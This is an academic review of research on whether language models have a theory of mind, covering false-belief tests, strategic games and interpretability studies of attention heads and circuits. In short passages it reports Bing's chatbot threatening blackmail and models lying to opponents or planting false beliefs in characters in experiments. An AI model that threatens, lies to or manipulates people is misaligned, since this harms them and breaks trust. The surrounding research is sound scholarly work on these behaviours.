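Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about these results partly because they are asking different questions. Suppose a person sees an action, A, and uses some computation, f, to reach a judgement, M, about the mental state behind it. A model starts from the same action and uses its own computation, f′, to reach its own judgement, M′. Asking whether the model has a theory of mind may mean asking whether M = M′ (weak equivalence) or whether f = f′ (much closer to strong equivalence). Even if f = f′, the shared computation might be a simulation rather than a theory.

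They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, that suggests it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognised itself, or that the test is useless for children.

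Hu and colleagues are only partly right that most claims that models have a theory of mind rest on matching behaviour, while most claims that they lack one are about computation. Ullman's altered stories also test behaviour, and the models' answers to them did not match people's. If two systems answer the same question differently, something in their workings must differ, but the difference may be as small as one wrong entry in a calculator's table. Failure on an altered story therefore shows that a model works differently from people in some way, but not whether it lacks one fact or uses an entirely different method.

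Fitting rival mathematical models to a long series of choices can reveal more about the computation behind them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models from 2025. In one game, an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People's choices best matched a mathematical model in which players anticipate how their own choices will influence their opponent. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game and outperformed them at rock-paper-scissors by adjusting to more sophisticated opponents.

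However, a model could score well without predicting well. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time. Also, a fitted formula is only the best of those the researchers tried.

### Boxes, baskets and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, proposed a test of whether a model has any theory of how mental states cause behaviour, even one unlike a human's. A model with such a theory should apply it in different settings and use it both to predict actions and to explain them. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024.

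In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason believed was in each container and which fruit he liked, and asked which container he would open. They tried all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the actual contents. GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a set of rules that took account of beliefs, desires and effort than with versions that left out one or more of these.

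The second setting was a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replaced apples and oranges, and waiting replaced walking. Muchovej and colleagues regard the two settings as logically equivalent, so a predictor with one general theory should give matching answers in both. But the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its judgements about what the character believed and 0.18 for its judgements about what he liked.

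The settings are not quite equivalent, though. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can open a box containing both and take an apple, but nobody can watch only the action in an action-romance film. Consider a predictor who assumes that any romance ruins a film for someone who dislikes romance. There are 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. This predictor would choose the farther container in four of them and the later film in four, but only two of these would correspond. The correlation would be

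(27 × 2 − 4 × 4) / (4 × 23) ≈ 0.41,

even though the predictor used a single theory throughout. GPT-4o's 0.48 is therefore weak evidence that it had no general theory.

The researchers' other test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. Suppose Jason thinks the box contains apples and the basket contains oranges, and he walks to the basket. If a model infers that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that someone with those beliefs who dislikes apples will walk to the basket. GPT-4o's explanations and predictions often did not match in this way, which suggests that it did not derive both from one causal model. But Muchovej and colleagues go too far when they call the two unrelated, because their evidence shows only that the agreement was less than near-perfect. They also compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people, who may be inconsistent too.

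In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026) gave five models an adapted version of the Strange Stories, a more familiar test in which readers explain things like lies, jokes and sarcasm. Earlier and smaller models did worse when the text contained fewer clues, and irrelevant details sometimes misled them. GPT-4o matched the human volunteers even in the hardest conditions. This success is compatible with its inconsistency about Jason, because a predictor can have good information about many social situations without deriving it all from one theory.

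### Models that write out their reasoning

Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's. They wrote two new stories for each kind, so that no model could have seen them in training.

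The models did well on five of the seven kinds. Claude scored 10 out of 10 on these with its reasoning switched on and 7 out of 10 with it off. No model fully solved the other two. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent container, and the other models got none. In the other kind, objects lie on top of things instead of inside them. Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he comes back, but Claude predicted that he would look on the chest, and its reasoning called this a classic false-belief task.

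De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these stories by picturing the scene, which language models can't easily do. Claude's remark suggests it may instead have recognised the type of story and given the usual answer. Either way, Claude overlooked what a character can plainly see, much as GPT-4 did in 2023.

The paper reprints results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, who used paraphrased stories like Maxi's, in which the character's belief is sometimes true. The results suggest that success on false-belief stories can come with worse performance on true-belief stories.

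| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The two reasoning models may have relied on something like the rule that people in these stories are mistaken. Anyone who saw only their false-belief results would have credited them with a much better understanding.

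### Missing knowledge or limited memory

A model may fail an altered test because it lacks some information about minds, has the information but doesn't use it, or doesn't track the events in the story. Researchers can try to distinguish these explanations by supplying one missing element and checking whether the answers improve.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. When the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. They take the improvement as a sign that models can do more than standard tests reveal. But each question had two possible answers, so 63.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The reminder mostly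 stopped Llama from consistently choosing the wrong answer, which is little evidence that it could reliably predict behaviour from beliefs.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) provides better evidence of a memory limit. It tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a team game. Players see objects go into containers while people enter and leave the room. One player must then say what a certain container holds, and a correct answer earns a point for that player's team. A player can give up half a point to tell a teammate the answer beforehand, which is worth doing only if the teammate has a false belief.

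Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched the ten human players at judging what others knew. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little effect on these models, but they did worse when someone's beliefs changed more times. We would expect this if the models were tracking beliefs with limited capacity.

Ackerman also checked whether the models understood the game. In scenarios that required telling apart true and false beliefs, six models chose the right action 64% of the time on average. This rose to 97% when they received a list of what each player knew and believed. When they read the original story and only had to say what the teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time. The models could therefore work out the belief when asked and act on it when told, but they often failed to do both together.

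Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance at recognising when it lacked information. A model playing someone who left the room while others stayed inside should ask a teammate what has changed, but the models usually acted as if they already knew. This is some evidence against the view that models understand others in the way Goldman proposed, by starting from their own mental states. But the tasks differ in more than whose knowledge is tested. The story describes every change that a teammate missed, whereas the model has to realise that something may have changed during its own absence that the story doesn't mention.

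You, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in September 2026 for *Beyond Belief Nesting*, and even these had trouble with beliefs about beliefs. Many questions about such beliefs are easier than they sound. If Maxi and his mother watched the chocolate's last move together, you can work out where Maxi thinks his mother thinks it is just by remembering that move. The researchers wrote stories in which a different event determines each layer of belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

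| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People also found these questions very hard. In a small pilot study, they answered only 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. They could not reread the stories, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but such low scores do not show that people lack a theory of mind. When the models went wrong, they often answered a simpler question with fewer layers of belief, which also looks like a problem of keeping track.

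You and colleagues then had each model turn the story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary computer program answered from the list. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on written stories with four layers rose to 76%, from 42% with step-by-step reasoning. The models had evidently extracted much of the information they needed. But the researchers supplied part of the theory by giving the program the rules that people believe what they last learned and keep believing it until something changes, so the improvement does not show that the models already had that part.

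### Tiehen's argument from missing behaviour

The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues that language models pass these tests by a different mechanism from ours. The article appeared in *Philosophy of AI*, a journal hosted by the University of Cologne. Its main argument is as follows:

1. A system that learns only which things go together cannot discover what causes what, unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen takes this from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.
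2. Standard language models learn only which things go together, and start with no causal assumptions.
3. A theory of mind is a theory of what mental states cause and what causes them.
4. Standard language models therefore have no theory of mind.

Tiehen illustrates the first step with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This is probably because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone does not rule out that prayer causes rain.

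Tiehen proposes that models pass false-belief tests by learning statistical relations involving words for mental states and using them to continue a story. People have to infer mental states because they can't see them, but the words for mental states are visible in text. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying".

Tiehen supports this by arguing that a system that understood minds should constantly use that understanding to pursue its goals, through threats, pleas, lies or offers to trade useful information. Tiehen finds little evidence that models do this. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail a philosopher, but it took no further steps and had no clear aim.

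The second step is doubtful. Besides records like those from Murcia, text describes experiments and what people did after someone told them the truth or hid something from them. Richens and Everitt proved that a system that makes good enough decisions across many interventions has learned a causal model, however it was trained. The argument also assumes theory-theory. If people predict each other by simulation, a model could lack a causal theory of mind and still predict behaviour the way people do.

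Statistical relations between words for mental states do not explain all the results either. The stories in Ackerman's game describe people moving objects and leaving rooms, and contain hardly any such words. A model could still have learned associations between these events and what people do next, but that would be a behaviour rule like those proposed for apes, and the same question would remain of whether many rules or one inner variable produces the model's predictions.

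Some evidence supports a difference between models and people. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows, but that patterns in language did not fully explain people's sensitivity. People apparently use something that text alone does not supply, though it need not be a causal theory.

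Newer models also show some of the behaviour that Tiehen found missing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told models which beliefs to create in a group of characters. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but not talk to them. To give Maxi a false belief about where his chocolate is, for example, a model would have to send him out before moving the chocolate. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. In Ackerman's game, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes lied to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly.

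The researchers set the goals in both studies, and Tiehen could reply that a system with a theory of mind should use it unprompted. But a model's failure to use an ability is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. A model may know how to manipulate people but have no aim that manipulation would serve, or its developers may have trained it not to. Ackerman found that the most recent models lied less than earlier ones from the same companies and suggests that training may be the reason.

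Showing the behaviour is not conclusive either. In Slater's task, a character's beliefs depend on which events that character witnessed. A model could succeed by tracking where each character last saw each object, which is all a minimal theory of mind requires.

### When a later model stops failing

If a new model passes a test that an older one failed, it may have the same mechanism with more memory. Claude's results with reasoning on and off are the clearest case, because the network was presumably the same both times. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The question may have hinted that the answer was wrong, but Claude evidently had the information it needed.

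De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. This seems right about what the model has stored, but a mechanism also includes the steps from input to answer, and those change when a model lists who saw what before answering. Similarly, someone who works out 17 × 8 on paper may use the same multiplication table as someone who does it mentally, but writes down intermediate results that the other person has to remember.

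A company may also have trained the new model on the published test. Hu and colleagues call this "training away", because the failures disappear while the underlying computation stays the same. It resembles patching a behaviour rule. This doesn't seem to have happened with the transparent container test, which models still failed in De Haan's study years after Ullman published it.

Researchers could use Davies's idea of seeing how a speaker revises a language to tell a patch from a more general change. They could teach a model the right answer to a few stories about transparent containers, then test it on stories about flowers lying on suitcases. If it improved on both, it probably used a single piece of information about seeing and knowing, whereas improvement only on containers would probably mean it had learned a patch.

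Saxena and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a solved example from the same family of scenarios. Its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging that behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If both answers had depended on one representation of what the character knew, we would expect them to improve together. However, the example may simply have made Llama favour one of the two possible answers, and we cannot tell from its outputs alone which explanation is correct.

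## Evidence from inside brains and networks

When outputs don't settle which mechanism a system uses, researchers can examine the system's parts. A part can be active during a task without helping to produce the answer. The table calculator's screen, for example, lights up for every multiplication but plays no role in working out the product. Changing a stored entry is more informative, because only the answers that depend on that entry should change. To show that a part helps produce the output, researchers have to alter it and observe the change in output that their account of the mechanism predicts.

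### Beliefs and outdated photographs in the brain

To predict where Maxi will look, people have to remember the chocolate's old location. They might do this with a general ability to remember how things used to be, which need not involve thinking about minds. A task Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990 helps to separate this ability from thinking about minds. Someone photographs an object, the object is moved, and people are asked where it is in the photograph. The right answer is the old location, as in the false-belief task, but nobody has a false belief.

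In 2003, Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that certain brain regions respond to stories about beliefs but not to stories about outdated photographs. The regions include the temporo-parietal junctions, one on each side of the brain towards the back. Saxe added in 2005 that these regions also do not respond to stories about physical causes, a person's appearance, or sensations such as thirst and tiredness.

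Theory-theory and simulation theory can both explain this finding. According to theory-theory, people use laws about beliefs, which would not help them with the photograph. According to simulation theory, people can pretend to believe what Maxi believes, but the photograph story has nobody to simulate. The finding mainly counts against the idea that people answer both questions with only one general process.

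Some neuroscientists had proposed that people simulate each other with mirror neurons, which fire in monkeys both when the animal grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Saxe argued against this because the brain regions that respond to beliefs are not the ones that researchers had identified as the human mirror system. Saxe also suggested a direct test. A monkey watches an experimenter look at an apple on a table, and a screen then blocks the experimenter's view. Someone removes the apple while only the monkey can see, and the experimenter reaches for it. If mirror neurons represent the reasons for actions, they should fire even though there is no apple to grasp.

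This is a good argument against basing all mind-reading on mirror neurons, but it does little to challenge Goldman's version of simulation theory. People could run their decision-making on pretend beliefs in regions outside the mirror system. To test that, researchers would need to know whether the same regions produce people's own decisions. Brain scans also only record activity, so evidence would be stronger if disruption or damage to these regions impaired predictions about Maxi more than answers about photographs.

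### Two groups of attention heads

Researchers can intervene much more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can record and replace any number inside the model. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that move information from earlier words to later ones.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the heads that a model uses in false-belief tasks. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads, and repeated some of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B-it, which has 1,472. They wrote matched prompts of three kinds:

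| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice go to find the food truck? | Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
| Photograph: where does it show the truck? | The photographer takes it before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python code: what is in list b? | b is a separate copy of list a, so a later change to a does not affect it | b is another name for list a, so a later change to a affects it too |

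The researchers then copied the output of one head from one prompt into the same place in another. Consider these two stories:

- The truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice doesn't see it move. She will go to Elm Avenue.
- The truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice sees it move. She will go to Elm Avenue.

Suppose we copy a head's output from the story in which Alice misses the move into the story in which she sees it. The answer to both stories is "Elm Avenue", so a head that carries only the answer should make no difference. But a head that carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards the truck's old location, which is Juniper Lane in the second story. To find heads that carry the answer itself, the researchers used pairs in which Alice misses the move both times but the two streets swap places.

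Each effect is measured as the change in the gap between the model's scores for two possible next words. If "Juniper" starts three points behind "Elm" and finishes one point ahead after the copying, the head's score is 1 − (−3) = 4.

In Qwen, the heads that detect an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieve the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21. For pairs of stories that differed in both respects, each head's score was close to the sum of its two separate scores (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma showed the same pattern.

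Mostly the same heads detected outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and separate copies of a list in code. The correlation between the heads' scores was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs, and 0.87 for beliefs and code. The researchers also took the average difference that being out of date made to 22 of these heads in one task, and added it to the same heads in a second task. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of adding the second task's own difference.

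| Prompt | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence that the model's answers about beliefs depend on a general mechanism, because a signal from photographs changes those answers at least as much as a signal from beliefs does. The result also makes it unlikely that the model is just repeating memorised answers, since the code prompts contain no story. The other rows show that the tasks share only part of the mechanism, or that it works somewhat differently in each task.

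A simpler explanation is that the heads track word order. In the stories, the answer for an outdated belief is always the first location mentioned. Sahin and colleagues tested this explanation in the code task by keeping the answer in the same position while changing whether the list was a copy. Copying the heads' outputs still changed the model's preference by nearly as much as before. This makes word order an unlikely explanation for the code results, but they had no equivalent check for the stories.

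The code task also helped show what the heads detect. A copied list may differ from the original in one item but still match it in the item the question is about. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a separate copy, and hardly at all on whether the item in question differed. If the same holds for beliefs, the heads may indicate that Alice has missed something rather than that she is wrong about the truck.

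A further experiment tested how the two groups of heads work together. The researchers changed the out-of-date signal just before the later heads and measured which words those heads drew on. When they removed the signal from false-belief stories, the heads drew more on the truck's current location than on its old one, but the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 93% to 64%. The signal evidently influences where the later heads get the answer, but the model must also have other ways to reach it.

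Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), covered only beliefs and photographs. It concluded that the findings were evidence against both memorisation and machinery specific to minds. The later paper has more evidence but is more cautious. It allows that the model may also have circuits for beliefs that the researchers did not find, or may rely on very abstract templates. This caution is justified, because a search for shared heads cannot rule out others.

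### How a model looks up a belief

To answer the question, the model has to retrieve what Alice believed as well as detect that her belief is out of date. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in three models, including the same version of Qwen. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple classifier could read a character's beliefs from a model's internal numbers, and that altering those numbers changed the model's performance. These findings do not explain how the model gets from the story to its answer.

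Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in four steps:

1. It labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order in the story. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label "second drink".
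3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the end of the text. It matches them with the stored ones and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses the label "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because in each one the model retrieves information that it stored at an earlier word.

They tested this account with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the numbers at the end of this text into the first story, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so these layers contain the answer itself. But copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. We would expect this if those layers contain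 the label "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. This result is strong evidence for the account, since few rival explanations would predict "beer".

Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. The model then creates another label linking the two characters and uses it to add what one character did to what the other knows. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what information the model retrieves in this case.

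The account fits well with Sahin and colleagues' results. They suggest that their out-of-date signal determines whether a lookback retrieves the old value or the current one. The stored labels also resemble the registrations in Apperly and Butterfill's minimal theory of mind, because they connect a person, an object and a state of that object. A model could do all this without any general concept of belief. Neither team found the model using its own decision-making to predict a character's decisions, but neither looked for this.

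Prakash and colleagues used only stories whose questions the models answered correctly, so they did not examine what goes wrong when models fail. Both teams used simple stories with one layer of belief and studied models released in 2024. The leading models of 2026 may work differently.

### Searching a model as if it were a brain

The brain and language models seem to process beliefs differently. Some brain regions respond more to beliefs than to photographs, while Qwen uses many of the same attention heads for both. Sahin and colleagues also cite evidence that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction reflects which situation someone has in mind, whether or not that person is right. The heads that detect outdated beliefs in Qwen do roughly the opposite, since they carry information about whether a belief is out of date but not about its content.

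However, the methods differ too. Subtracting activity for photographs from activity for beliefs removes whatever the two tasks share, so people may have a general mechanism like Qwen's that this comparison cannot reveal. Some neuroscientists have also questioned whether the comparison tests theory of mind rather than working memory.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied the neuroscientists' method to 20 language models. They tested whether models use the same resources for theory of mind and for pragmatic language, which requires working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. They looked for units that were more active for one set of stories than for another. One comparison was based on Saxe and Kanwisher's stories about beliefs and outdated photographs. They then set the selected units, at most 1% of the total, to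 zero.

Switching off these units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatic language more than switching off the same number of relatively inactive units, averaged over all the models and comparisons. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share resources. They could not establish that pragmatic language suffered more than basic language ability. In selected models, accuracy fell about as much on a task that only required keeping track of objects. This fits Sahin and colleagues' view that models use general mechanisms to answer questions about beliefs, even though some of the units were chosen because they responded more to beliefs than to photographs.

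Setting units to zero can also mislead researchers about what information those units contain. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This suggested that the selected neurons contained information about capitals. But the answers hardly changed when Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had for other questions. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they were providing something the network needed regardless of the question.

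This worry applies to Tsvilodub and colleagues' results, but less to Sahin's and Prakash's, because both teams replaced numbers with those from a matched story instead of with zeros. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give another reason for caution about shared parts. They found that a model's circuits for different tasks share most of their attention heads and other large components, even when the tasks are unrelated. Disabling one task's circuit reduced accuracy on a second task about as much as disabling the second task's own circuit did. Shared heads alone would therefore be weak evidence of a shared way of detecting outdated information. Sahin and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because a signal from one task had the predicted effect in another.

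### Two networks that draw the same skull

Comparing brains with models is difficult because their parts are so different. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks with the same arrangement of units and the same output. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and gives its colour, so the complete picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid.

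The original network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each generation. Kumar and colleagues started the other network with random weights and trained it with gradient descent, the standard method, until its picture was effectively identical. They compare the first network, imperfectly, to a human brain and the second to a language model that has learned to imitate the brain's outputs.

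The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the picture recognisable as a skull and largely symmetrical. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without any clear meaning. The pattern of each unit's activity explains this difference. The Picbreeder network establishes the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses it for both sides of the face, while the trained network represents the two sides as symmetrical only in its last layer.

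Evans imagined two speakers who understand the same sentences but, after an injury, lose the ability to understand different ones. The skull networks are a real case of this kind, and they differ in the causal structure that Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, but they also published the complete set. They considered whether the trained network might contain the same features, represented by combinations of many units. This is unlikely, because changing many weights at once in random directions gave a similar result.

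Such differences may also affect what a network can learn. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used one network to reward another for having regular internal patterns. In a repeat of the experiment with a picture of a butterfly, the output was nearly the same but the internal patterns were more orderly. When they used the method on a network learning a kind of arithmetic, it needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it had not seen. Evans likewise expected speakers with different internal states to learn new sentences at different rates.

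Kumar and colleagues think large language models may have the same kind of disorder, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made a mistake with chickens, ducks and geese. They say such errors can disappear in larger models even if the disorder remains. That is possible, but then a lack of errors in newer models cannot count against their view.

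### When several circuits fit one network

A researcher who finds a circuit that explains a network's answers may have found only one of many. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate this, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

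The researchers found 85 different parts of the network that each gave every answer correctly on their own. On average, they could interpret each part as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways. They also started from two methods of calculation, searched for places where the network might carry them out, and found a total of 159 ways to fit the two methods to the network. Both methods passed the standard test, which requires that changing a step of the method has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units.

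Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. The model had to complete sentences such as "Maxi and Anna were in the kitchen, and Maxi gave the chocolate to" with the right name. They found two circuits that each did this perfectly, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Yavuz similarly found that separate subsets of a group of 12 neurons could each change a model's answer.

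A good fit between the steps of a method and a network's numbers is poor evidence that the network uses that method if the matching procedure is complicated enough to do the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any method fits any network perfectly if there is no limit on the form of the match. In its experiments, even networks with random weights came close to a perfect fit. This is less of a problem for Prakash and colleagues, who copied complete sets of numbers between stories or selected simple parts of them.

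Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not show whether two predictors work in the same way. Another is to choose the simplest circuit, although it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. A more promising reply is to set stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues also accept that the problem might be less severe in larger networks, but Chen and colleagues' results make this less likely.

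Philosophers have questioned whether there should be a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that biologists and neuroscientists describe mechanisms at several levels, none of which is the only correct one. This is right, since a description of Qwen's attention heads and a description of the individual numbers inside them can both be correct. But it does not resolve the examples from Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

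In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that were repeating words from earlier in a text. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits looked different, even when the researchers repeated the search with words of the same kind. But connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers concluded that the circuits were partial maps of one computation.

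They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy a word from the text after one signal and to give a memorised answer after another. The same tests found two mechanisms in these models. This makes their negative result more convincing, although they did not test for differences within individual components.

Different circuit diagrams are therefore not enough to show that two predictors work differently. A better test is whether a part that does a job in one situation can do it in another. Sahin and colleagues found that it could when they used a signal from photographs in stories about beliefs. Researchers can also detect a difference without a unique diagram. Kumar and colleagues changed every weight in the network that learned to copy the skull, and none of the changes produced the orderly variations they had found in the original network.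 That difference doesn't depend on which circuits someone identifies in the two networks.
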